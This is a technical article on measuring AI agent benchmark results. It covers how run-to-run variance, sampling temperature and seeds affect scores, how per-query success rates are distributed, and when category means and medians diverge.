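| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Score at suggested temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
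| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst scores come from these runs. A single run of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 could have scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%, so an improvement of two or three points between two single runs could be luck.

The spread between runs persisted at temperature 0 and did not shrink in any configuration. Bjarnason and colleagues note that it sometimes grew, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance.

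Differences between runs persist because a single changed token affects everything after it. The model writes each new token based on all the earlier text, so a different word can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two attempts first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both are very early in an attempt, with token 5 about 0.5% of the way through.

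In one query, the agent has to add a method to Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first looked inside a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the query.

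The two attempts diverged before either called a tool, so the tools can't have caused the split. We can be less sure that the wording decided the outcome, since each continuation might succeed sometimes and fail other times. Testing this would require restarting many attempts from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates.

### Longer tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that longer tasks amplify variance because an early difference has more time to grow. They did not vary task length, and they leave the question to future work.

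Their own results give a reason to doubt this, because attempts already diverge within the first percent of their length, so a longer task can't add much divergence of that kind. Different paths can also end the same way. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified queries, at temperature 0.5. With every model, most queries had either five successes or none. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 27 of the 50 every time, although its code changes for the same query had an average similarity of only 0.13 on a scale up to 1.

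The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is greatest when the success probability is 50%, and a longer task can move the probability toward or away from that point. For example, if an agent has to get every step right and succeeds at each independently with a probability of 95%, its chance of completing the task is 95% with one step, about 49% with 14 steps and about 8% with 50.

| Steps | Success probability | Variance of one attempt |
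|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.18 |
| 14 | 49% | 0.25 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.04 |

Making the task longer first raises the variance, then lowers it as the agent starts to fail almost every time. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, which would change the numbers but not the variance's upper limit of 0.25.

Data from mathematics problems are weak evidence that longer runs vary more, because the models that write longer answers also solve far more of the problems. In Yuan and colleagues' BF16 experiment, the two reasoning models, which write very long answers, had standard deviations of 9.15 and 4.60 points on AIME'24, while the two ordinary models had less than 2 points. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a success rate of 12.3% for one of the ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against 52.3% for the reasoning model with the largest spread. A model that fails nearly every problem has little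 room to vary, however long its answers are. A fair test would compare tasks of different lengths on which the agent has similar success rates.

### What a seed controls

Results reported "over five seeds" can come from different kinds of experiments, because "seed" can refer to the number used to initialize token sampling, generate the environment or select the queries.

| Purpose of the seed | What it holds constant | What still varies |
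|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random numbers that pick tokens | Rounding, tools, timing, simulated users and graders |
| Environment | The generated starting state and other random draws in the environment | The agent's text and actions, server load, real networks and graders |
| Choice of queries | Which queries the agent attempts | Everything that happens during an attempt |

A fixed token-sampling seed repeats the random numbers used to pick tokens, but the token probabilities can still change between runs. In the example where the probability of "know" was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, suppose the sampler picks "know" for any random number from 0 up to that probability, and "have" for the next range of numbers. A random number of 0.48 then picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the same random numbers apply to different sentences from then on. This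 is how a model can produce different text for the same prompt with the same seed and settings, as *CoRun* describes. At temperature 0 the sampling seed has no effect, because the software makes no random draws.

Repeated attempts at a query need different sampling seeds, because reusing a seed on a deterministic system would just repeat the same attempt, as cached replies do. *DoubtLess* (2026), which tests a way of shortening models' reasoning, derives each seed from the problem, the attempt number and the experimental setting.

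An environment seed might fix the names and orders in a simulated shop, or the opponents in a game. In RevengeBench, Rahmani and colleagues draw 20 opponents from a pool of 39 in each round, so even a perfectly consistent agent could see different games. Fixing the draw would remove that difference. A seed may not fix later events, because these can depend on what the agent does. If a seed makes the fifth tool call fail, that call could be a harmless lookup in one attempt and an essential payment in another. *SaaS-Bench* also locks its "seed data", but this means the records initially in its databases, not a random seed.

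A seed for choosing queries matters when a tester runs only part of a benchmark. For example, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev compared harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, balanced across groups of tasks. If the tasks within such groups are chosen at random, others need the seed to repeat the selection. A different seed can select different queries, so two testers could get different scores even from an agent that always gets the same result on a given query. The spread of scores over five such seeds doesn't measure run-to-run variance, because it mixes differences between queries with differences between attempts.

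### Repeatable but imprecise

If a tester makes everything deterministic and fixes every seed, the agent gets the same score each time, so the standard deviation between runs is zero. But that score is still only one draw, and a different seed could have produced another. For the model that averaged 52.3% on AIME'24, a seed one standard deviation below the average would give about 46%, and every rerun with that seed would give the same score.

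Averaging over different seeds reduces this error. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two five-run averages on AIME can differ. With a standard deviation of 6.3 points per run, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of 4 points.

Exact repetition still lets a developer replay a failure to find its cause, and lets another laboratory check that it has installed the benchmark correctly. But a repeatable result can still be wrong. On 19 of Mehta's 50 queries, GPT-5 submitted a code change in all five attempts and none of the changes passed the tests. The wrong changes for the same query also resembled one another far more than changes for unrelated queries did, which suggests that the model kept misreading the problem in the same way.

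### Temperature 0 can change the score

Setting the temperature to 0 also changes how the agent behaves. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, a difference of more than twenty standard errors. In R2E-Gym, its score fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Devstral-2's score hardly changed in either harness, so no general correction can convert a score at temperature 0 into one at a normal temperature.

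Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which doesn't necessarily produce the most likely complete answer, let alone the best one. Bjarnason and colleagues think that DeepSWE-preview benefits from the exploration that sampling allows. They did not test this explanation directly, but Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that their mathematics models reached higher peak accuracy at higher temperatures, though with less stable scores.

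An agent's success probability on each query therefore depends on the temperature. A developer who plans to run DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 can't use the 20.4% measured at temperature 0 to estimate its success rate, and ten more runs at temperature 0 would only make the temperature 0 figure more precise.

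## The shape of per-query success distributions and what makes them skewed

An agent's per-query distribution is the distribution of its success probabilities across all the queries of a benchmark. Agents with similar averages can have distributions with very different shapes. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of the 507 queries in Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3 57.4%, but GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome in all 20 attempts on 378 queries, compared with 99 for Kimi-K3.

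### Skewed and U-shaped distributions

A distribution is skewed when its values stretch further to one side than to the other. In a right-skewed distribution of success rates, the agent fails most queries nearly every time and does well on a handful. A left-skewed distribution is the mirror image. A U-shaped distribution has one peak near zero, another near one, and little in between. It is also skewed if one peak is taller, as in the ten-query example, where seven queries had success rates of 10% or less and two had 95% or more.

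The Beta distribution can take all of these shapes. Its density at p is:

f(p) = p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b)

B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1, and the mean is a/(a + b). If a is below 1, the exponent a − 1 is negative, so the density rises without limit as p approaches zero. If b is below 1, the same happens as p approaches one. The distribution has a single hump when both are above 1 and is flat when both equal 1. The distribution is right-skewed when b is larger than a and left-skewed when a is larger than b.

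| Distribution | Shape | Mean | Queries with p below 10% | Queries with p above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4) | Right-skewed | 20% | 34% | Almost none |
| Beta(4, 1) | Left-skewed | 80% | Almost none | 34% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | U-shaped, symmetric | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Beta(0.15, 0.34), fitted to the ten queries | U-shaped, right-skewed | 31% | 53% | 15% |

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted Beta distributions to results on difficult mathematics and coding problems. He modeled the probability of failure. Converted to the probability of success, his typical parameters are a ≈ 0.35 and b between 2 and 20. These distributions peak at zero but not at one, and their means range from about 2% to 15%. Levi inferred them from how quickly the chance of at least one success grew with more attempts, not from counts for each problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys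 Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also models per-problem success with a Beta distribution.

The Beta distribution is convenient, but real queries may not follow it. If a fifth of a benchmark's queries are broken and the agent solves each of the rest about 70% of the time, the true distribution has a spike at exactly zero and a hump near 0.7, which no Beta distribution can match.

### Few attempts exaggerate the extremes

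With one attempt per query, every observed success rate is 0% or 100%, so the distribution looks U-shaped even if the agent has the same success probability on every query. A single run gives an estimate of the mean but no information about the shape of the underlying distribution.

The next table shows how this artefact shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Each cell gives the expected share of queries the agent never solves, then the share it always solves.

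| Attempts per query | p = 30% on every query | Flat distribution of p | Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| 3 | 34%, 3% | 25%, 25% | 31%, 31% |
| 8 | 6%, 0% | 11%, 11% | 20%, 20% |
| 20 | 0.1%, 0% | 5%, 5% | 13%, 13% |

If the distribution of per-query success rates is flat, every number of successes from 0 to n in n attempts is equally likely, so each extreme gets 1/(n + 1) of the queries. With three attempts per query, half of the queries would therefore have all-or-nothing results. If the published shares at both extremes are well above 1/(n + 1), the true distribution is probably U-shaped.

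### Correcting the observed distribution

A beta-binomial model accounts for the two sources of spread. It assumes that each query's p comes from a Beta distribution and that the number of successes then follows the binomial distribution with that p. Averaging over the unknown p gives the probability of s successes in n attempts:

P(s) = C(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b)

The tester chooses the a and b that make the observed counts most likely. For their olympiad problems, Hasan and colleagues did this by maximizing the sum, over all problems, of log B(a + s, b + n − s) − log B(a, b). They left out the C(n, s) term because it doesn't depend on a or b. The fitted Beta(a, b) is an estimate of the true distribution, without the noise from having few attempts.

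Sorting the observed rates into bins and fitting a Beta distribution to the bins does not remove this noise. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tested such a method on success probabilities drawn from a flat distribution. The fitted curve was visibly skewed and put too much weight on the lowest success rates.

Nguyen's small coding agent, which never solved 83 of 128 queries in eight attempts each, gives a good test of the beta-binomial model. It always solved 10 and had mixed results on the other 35. It succeeded in 200 of the 1,024 attempts, or 19.5%. Under the model, the chance of no successes in eight attempts is:

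b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 7)/(a + b + 7)

Fitting the distribution to a mean of 19.5% and an unsolved share of 83/128 gives a ≈ 0.105 and b ≈ 0.433. The fit does not use the number of queries the agent always solved, so that number can serve as a check. The fitted distribution predicts 9.6 such queries, and there were 10.

In the fit, 67% of queries fall below p = 10%, 8% fall above 90%, and only a quarter fall in between, so the distribution is U-shaped and strongly right-skewed. About 52% of queries, or 67 of the 128, fall below p = 1%. By that estimate, at least about 16 of the 83 unsolved queries had a success probability above 1%. This last number depends heavily on the assumed Beta curve, because eight attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a success probability of 0.5% from one of 2%.

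There is also a shortcut that needs only two published numbers. Let m be the average success rate and q the share of pairs of attempts at the same query in which both attempts succeeded, averaged over queries. Because q estimates the average of p², m − q estimates the within-query variance and q − m² the between-query variance. For a Beta distribution, their ratio gives the sum of the two parameters:

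a + b = (m − q) / (q − m²)

Multiplying this sum by m gives a. The intraclass correlation, the between-query share of the total variance, is 1/(a + b + 1), so when a + b is small, most of the variation is between queries.

### How common the pattern is

Nguyen's other data have the same right-skewed shape. On a set of 48 queries with six attempts each, the agent never solved 34 and always solved five. On a third set of 231 queries, five variants of the agent each made four attempts per query. Every attempt failed on 135 of the queries, and every attempt succeeded on 13.

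In the Thinkingbox results, the shape of the per-query success distribution changes with model ability. The table lists nine of the 18 models. A flat distribution would put about 24 of the 507 queries at each extreme.

| Model | Average success | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
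| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 78 | 411 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 274 | 233 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 378 | 129 | 0 |

The direction of the skew depends on the model's average success rate. All six models with averages above 57% had more queries they always solved than queries they never solved. The other twelve, with averages of up to 51.7%, had more they never solved. Nine of the 18 models had more always-solved queries and more never-solved queries than a flat distribution would give, while the other nine had only more never-solved queries.

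The same model's success distribution can also have different shapes in different categories of query. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repair software while looking at it on screen, with three attempts at each of 36 web queries and 29 game queries.

| Category and model | Never solved | Solved once | Solved twice | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 3 | 2 | 22 |
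| Web, GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Web, Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Game, GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Game, GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Game, Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A flat distribution would put nine web queries, or about seven game queries, in each column. On the web queries, all three models' distributions are clearly U-shaped, and each model had mixed results on only five to seven of the 36. On the game queries, GPT-6 Astra's distribution is still U-shaped, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one of the 29 queries every time and never solved 20 of them.

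Three more benchmarks show a range of shapes:

- On *CWE-bench* (2026), in which agents repair security weaknesses, GPT-6 Astra solved 138 of 250 queries in all four attempts, 68 in none and 44 in some. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92.
- On *GameLogicBench* (2026), where coding agents made three attempts per query, Qwen-3.8-Max never solved 37.5% and always solved 27.8%. Kimi-K3 never solved 48.6% and always solved 15.3%.
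- On *AOI* (2026), a benchmark study of cloud diagnosis with five attempts at each of 86 queries, the agent never solved 29, always solved 14 and had mixed results on exactly half.

*AOI* describes its 29 unsolved queries as hard limits on the system's capability, but a query with a 10% chance of success per run is still quite likely to fail five times in a row.

The clearest exceptions are in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), which gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. An attempt counts as a success only if it meets every scored requirement. In the single-turn half, the agent gets one assignment, and in the multi-turn half it works with a simulated colleague who can change the instructions. The last column applies the shortcut to Rupawalla's published figures.

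| Setting and model | Never solved | Solved 1–7 times | Always solved | Fitted a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, Gemini 4 Argon | 6 | 19 | 0 | 0.56, 0.90 |
| Single-turn, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 0.26, 0.36 |
| Single-turn, Grok 4.7 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| Single-turn, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 12 | 8 | 0.43, 0.35 |
| Multi-turn, Gemini 4 Argon | 6 | 18 | 1 | 0.85, 1.5 |
| Multi-turn, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 16 | 2 | 0.62, 0.79 |
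| Multi-turn, Grok 4.7 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 2.8, 4.9 |
| Multi-turn, GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 9 | 5 | 0.14, 0.20 |

A flat distribution would put 19 of 25 queries in the middle, so finding 19 there is not strong evidence against a U shape. Gemini's and Grok's single-turn results both have 19, but Grok's fit has a single hump while Gemini's has shallow peaks at both ends. Gemini's fit also predicts about two queries that Gemini always solves, and there were none, so the peak near a success rate of one may not exist. Only Grok's multi-turn distribution has a pronounced hump, centered around 30% to 40%. All these parameters are rough because each setting has only 25 queries.

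Distributions with many queries at 0% success are therefore very common, at least when the agent is weak relative to the benchmark. Distributions with peaks at both 0% and 100% are also common, but many agents don't produce them. Testers need repeated attempts on each query to determine the shape, because two models can have different distributions on the same queries.

### Ability and difficulty

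One reason for extreme success rates is that p can't go below zero or above one. In psychometrics, the usual model of a test gives each query a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and success follows an S-shaped curve in the gap g between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 88% when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, and to 98% when the gap is 4. Widening the gap further makes almost no difference, so queries with very different difficulties can all have success rates near 100%. Likewise, queries well beyond the agent's ability can all have success rates near 0%, even if some are much harder than others.

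Suppose an agent's gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. The median query has g = −1 and therefore p = 27%, while the mean of p is about 38.5%. About 34% of queries have p below 10%, and 14% have p above 90%. If the agent's ability rises by 2, the mean gap becomes +1 and the two shares swap, with 14% of queries below 10% and 34% above 90%. The skew therefore changes direction as the agent improves, even though the queries stay the same.

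The U shape appears only when the gaps vary widely. When the gaps are centered on zero, the distribution of p has two peaks only if the standard deviation of the gaps exceeds √2, or about 1.4. When the gaps have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, only 12% of queries have p below 10% and almost none have p above 90%.

A wide range of gaps can come from queries that vary widely in difficulty or from an agent that behaves consistently. An agent that does nearly the same thing in every attempt will nearly always solve a given query or nearly always fail it. In the formula, this is equivalent to multiplying every gap by a constant. A difference in consistency could explain why GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have such different distributions on the same 507 queries.

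The model is too simple because it assumes a single scale of difficulty for all agents, so that a query that is easier for one agent is easier for every other. On *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 queries at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. With four attempts each, some of these cases are luck, but agents clearly can have different strengths. Nguyen's comparison of a small and a large model fits a single scale better. Of the 26 queries that both attempted, the large model solved 11 at least once, including all five that the small one solved.

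### Errors over many steps

An agent that has to get every step right rarely finishes a long task, as in the earlier example with 95% per step. If it gets each step right with probability r, it completes n steps with probability rⁿ. The table compares three cases, including one in which the agent makes mistakes in 2% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them.

| Steps | 98% per step | 98% per step, with repair | 99.9% per step |
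|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% | 82% |

If an agent completes each step correctly 98% of the time and never repairs its mistakes, a benchmark of tasks with these four lengths would have a right-skewed distribution of success rates. Raising per-step reliability to 99.9% would make nearly all of those rates high. A modest improvement in per-step reliability, or in repairing mistakes, can therefore change the whole distribution.

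In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a time-based version of this model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success probability on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T).

This model produces U shapes easily, because benchmark tasks often range from minutes to days. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 99% chance of completing a 1-minute task, 95% for 4 minutes, 84% for 15 minutes, 50% for 1 hour, 6% for 4 hours and nearly zero for 16 hours. Only one or two of these tasks are close enough to the half-life to have uncertain outcomes.

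The main objection is that agents can recover from errors, so the risk of failure need not be constant. Ord noted that human success rates fall more slowly with task length than his model predicts, possibly because people are better at correcting their mistakes. Tasks of equal length can also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A constant risk that gave 45% at one hour would give 4% at four hours. So a curve that pools many tasks can't show whether the risk is constant within each one.

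Length also explains only part of the differences between categories. In Thinkingbox, retail and auto insurance tasks need a similar number of actions, 4.4 and 4.7 on average, but the models' average success rate was 58.8% in retail and 33.2% in auto insurance. Travel bookings need about twice as many actions, 8.8, yet the models averaged 39.6% on them, higher than in auto insurance. The insurance tasks must be harder for other reasons, such as unfamiliar rules.

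Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-AgentBench*, varied task structure more deliberately, writing 100 queries for each of six patterns that ranged from a single call to one tool server to a sequence of dependent calls across several servers. Extra steps hurt some agents much more than others. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 47% on the simplest pattern to 9% on the most complex. Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in tool calling, fell only from 61% to 54%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 queries per pattern.

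### Queries with nearly fixed outcomes

An agent that can't get information it needs will fail on every attempt, except for lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues ran the same queries with and without access to the software's screen. For all 20 queries about operating online services, some necessary information appeared only on screen. Nine models averaged 0.6% on these without screen access and 50.0% with it. On web and game queries whose code and instructions contained everything necessary, screen access made almost no difference on average. The zeros in the restricted condition were mostly due to the missing access rather than the difficulty of the repair.

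An agent can also have all the information it needs and still make the same mistake every time. In one Bank-World task, agents had to divide $40,000 among partners. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol divided it correctly in all eight attempts, but Gemini 4 Argon got it wrong in all eight and Grok 4.7 in seven. All fifteen wrong answers gave identical payments, consistent with leaving out a $275 receivable. A single misunderstanding can therefore put one agent's success rate near zero on a query that another nearly always solves.

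A broken query or a wrong grader can produce zeros for every agent, so a query that no agent solves is worth checking, though it isn't necessarily broken. In Bank-World, Rupawalla found only one task that all four models failed in all 32 attempts. Every attempt failed the same check of how much money was available to pay suppliers. In an attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent had read the amount already borrowed but left it out, so this looks like an error the models share.

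Benchmark builders can rule out some of these faults by running a known correct solution. Nguyen kept only queries for which the reference patch passed the tests and an empty patch failed, so the grader accepted at least one solution to each of the 83 queries that his agent never solved. In 93% of its 3,212 failed attempts on Nguyen's workstation, the agent submitted a patch that the tests rejected. The tests might still reject other correct patches, so grader errors could explain a few of the zeros.

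Leaked answers have the opposite effect. If a query and its solution were in the model's training data, the agent may reproduce the solution nearly every time, and its success rate is then a poor guide to how it would do on new queries of the same kind. Rupawalla keeps Bank-World's environments and graders private to reduce this risk. Changing the details of a query and checking whether the agent still succeeds is a better test for a leak than a 100% success rate alone, because the query may be easy.

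### How benchmark builders choose queries

The distribution also depends on which queries the benchmark's builders keep. A benchmark can't distinguish between agents that all score 95%, so builders often prefer hard queries. Wang and colleagues used trial attempts during construction to check whether a task was trivial, out of reach or informative, and wrote harder variants of some tasks.

A benchmark built from queries that an agent failed in a few attempts will still include some that it can solve. Suppose a builder starts with queries whose success probabilities are uniformly distributed and keeps only those that a certain model fails three times out of three. The success probabilities of the remaining queries follow Beta(1, 4), the right-skewed distribution in the first table. The model scored 0% in those trials but will average 20% on new attempts, because it failed some of the queries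 by chance. Another model can have a quite different distribution on the same queries.

Benchmark builders can also reduce the number of queries with success rates stuck at zero by repairing or removing faulty queries. Guo and colleagues had a language model try each query several times and sent those with low success rates to human experts, who sometimes rewrote an ambiguous query or corrected the reference answer. Li and colleagues removed tasks with broken tools, unclear goals or inconsistent starting data. A review that looks only at queries with low success rates will miss those with overly lenient graders, because their success rates are high.

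### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on its own attempts by making successful behavior more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the agent makes a group of attempts at one query, and each attempt gets a score that depends on how its reward compares with the group's:

score = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5, so training shifts the agent toward what it did in the two successes. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Wang and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in these cases.

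For a query with success rate p, the chance that a group of eight attempts has mixed results is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% when p = 50%, 57% when p = 10%, and 8% when p = 1%. Training therefore acts mostly on queries with intermediate success rates and tends to move them toward 100%, while queries near 0% often stay there. An agent's distribution of success rates can start with a single peak and end up with one at each end.

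Training teams often strengthen this effect by choosing queries of medium difficulty. Li and colleagues trained agents on tasks outside the 507 in the benchmark. They first estimated the untrained model's success probability on each candidate task, then dropped candidates that were probably below 8% or above 90%, and in two of the three training runs also those above 60%. Milletarì and Kundu found that one of the trained models had a higher average success rate on the benchmark after training, but solved almost the same share of queries at least once in 20 attempts.

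Reinforcement learning can improve success on queries that the agent previously never solved, because a skill learned on one query can help with another. Training on worked solutions can also help with these queries, since it doesn't require the agent to succeed first. A tester can't infer the training method from the shape of the distribution. Reinforcement learning might produce the many all-or-nothing queries seen with GPT-6 Astra on Thinkingbox, but a wide range of difficulty or consistent misunderstandings could produce them too.

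## Why the mean and the median of a category can be far apart

The agent in the ten-query example had a mean success rate of 28.5% and a median of 5%. They differ because the distribution is strongly right-skewed, with the agent failing most of the queries nearly every time and doing well on only three.

### Three queries supply most of the mean

The agent succeeded in 57 of its 200 attempts. Queries 8, 9 and 10 accounted for 53 of those successes, and the other seven queries accounted for four. The next table shows how each summary changes when some queries are left out.

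| Queries counted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 28.5% | 5% |
| All but query 10 (rate 100%) | 20.6% | 5% |
| All but query 8 (rate 70%) | 23.9% | 5% |
| All but query 1 (rate 0%) | 31.7% | 5% |
| Only queries 1 to 7 | 2.9% | 0% |

Removing any single query leaves the median at 5%, because queries 5 and 6 both have that rate. Removing query 10 lowers the mean by almost eight points.

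The mean and the median can only be so far apart. If the median is m, half of the rates are at most about m and the other half are at most 1, so the mean can't exceed (1 + m)/2. By the same reasoning, it can't be lower than m/2. If the median is 5%, for example, the mean can be anywhere from about 2.5% to 52.5%. The gap also can't exceed the standard deviation of the rates, which is 40 points in the example, so the mean and median must be close together if all the queries in a category have similar success rates.

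### What each figure means

The mean is the chance that the agent succeeds in one attempt at a query drawn at random from the category. Multiplying it by the number of queries gives the expected number of successes. A company with 1,000 support tickets in the same mix as the ten queries should expect the agent to solve about 285 of them. Multiplying by the median would give 50, a large underestimate.

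The median describes the middle query. Half of the queries have a success rate of 5% or less, so if ten customers each brought a different one of these queries again and again, at least half of them would find the agent nearly useless. They could not have predicted this from the mean of 28.5%.

The mean and the median are both poor estimates of the agent's success rate on a particular query. In the example, no query has a success rate within 18 points of the mean. Guessing the mean (28.5%) for every query would be wrong by 36 points on average, and guessing the median (5%) would be wrong by 27.5 points.

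### Both summaries on a published benchmark

For each of Bank-World's 50 banking tasks, Rupawalla lists the category and how many of eight attempts each model passed, which is enough to calculate each category's mean and median. The largest category of multi-turn tasks, loan payoff and servicing, has 11 tasks, and the table also includes two smaller categories.

| Category and model | Successes in 8 attempts at each query, sorted | Mean | Median |
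|---|---|---|---|
| Loan servicing, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 46.6% | 50% |
| Loan servicing, Grok 4.7 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 39.8% | 37.5% |
| Loan servicing, Gemini 4 Argon | 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 7 | 35.2% | 25% |
| Loan servicing, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 6, 6, 7 | 27.3% | 0% |
| Multi-turn payments, Grok 4.7 | 2, 4, 5, 5 | 50% | 56.3% |
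| Multi-turn payments, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Trust, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0, 8, 8, 8 | 75% | 100% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's results on loan servicing resemble the ten-query example. It succeeds in more than a quarter of its attempts, but its median is 0% because it fails every attempt at six of the 11 queries. On multi-turn payments, its mean and median are both 50%, yet no query has a success rate near 50%. Agreement between the mean and median is therefore not evidence that the typical query has that success rate.

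In the trust category, the median is higher than the mean. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much agents speed up programs, describes the median as the most conservative of its three averages. That makes sense for speedups, because a few huge values can raise the mean. But success rates can also be left-skewed, which puts the median above the mean.

Models can rank differently by median than by mean. Over all 25 multi-turn tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 has a mean of 44.0% and a median of 50%, GPT-6.1 Sol 42.5% and 12.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 36.5% and 25%, and Grok 4.7 36.5% and 37.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore drops from second place by mean to last by median. Rupawalla found the differences between the models' multi-turn means inconclusive, so the ranking by mean is also uncertain.

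### The case for the median

Researchers who train agents to play video games have often preferred the median because one game can dominate the mean. They usually rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, with no upper limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) mentions two algorithms that scored above 50 on the game James Bond. In a set of 55 games, a score that high adds more than 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play on every game would.

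This argument is weaker for success rates, because they can't exceed 100%. One query can move the mean of ten queries by at most ten points, and the mean of a hundred by at most one. So the mean can be high only if the agent does well on a fair number of queries.

A better argument for the median is that it can be less sensitive to which queries a benchmark builder chooses. Suppose a builder adds two trivial queries to the ten-query example, and the agent always solves them. The mean rises from 28.5% to 40.4%, while the median only rises from 5% to 7.5%. The median loses this advantage when more trivial queries are added. With five instead of two, the mean rises to 52.3% and the median to 70%.

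### The case against the median

Most improvements don't change the median. If the agent learned to solve queries 7 to 10 every time, its mean would rise to 41% but its median would stay at 5%. In the Thinkingbox results of Li and colleagues, Grok-4.3 succeeded about three times as often as Mistral-Large-3 (14.4% against 4.7%), but both have a median of 0% because each failed all 20 attempts at more than half of the queries.

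The median change has the same weakness. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox's 98 retail queries. The success rate rose on 45 queries, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37. The mean gain was 3.9 points, but the median gain implied by those counts is zero.

The mean can hide changes too. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) measured the effect of giving agents "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. Of 49 tasks, three improved by between 4 and 18 points, one became 20 points worse, and 45 did not change. The gains and the loss nearly canceled, so the mean change was 0.34 points. The median change was zero because most tasks did not change.

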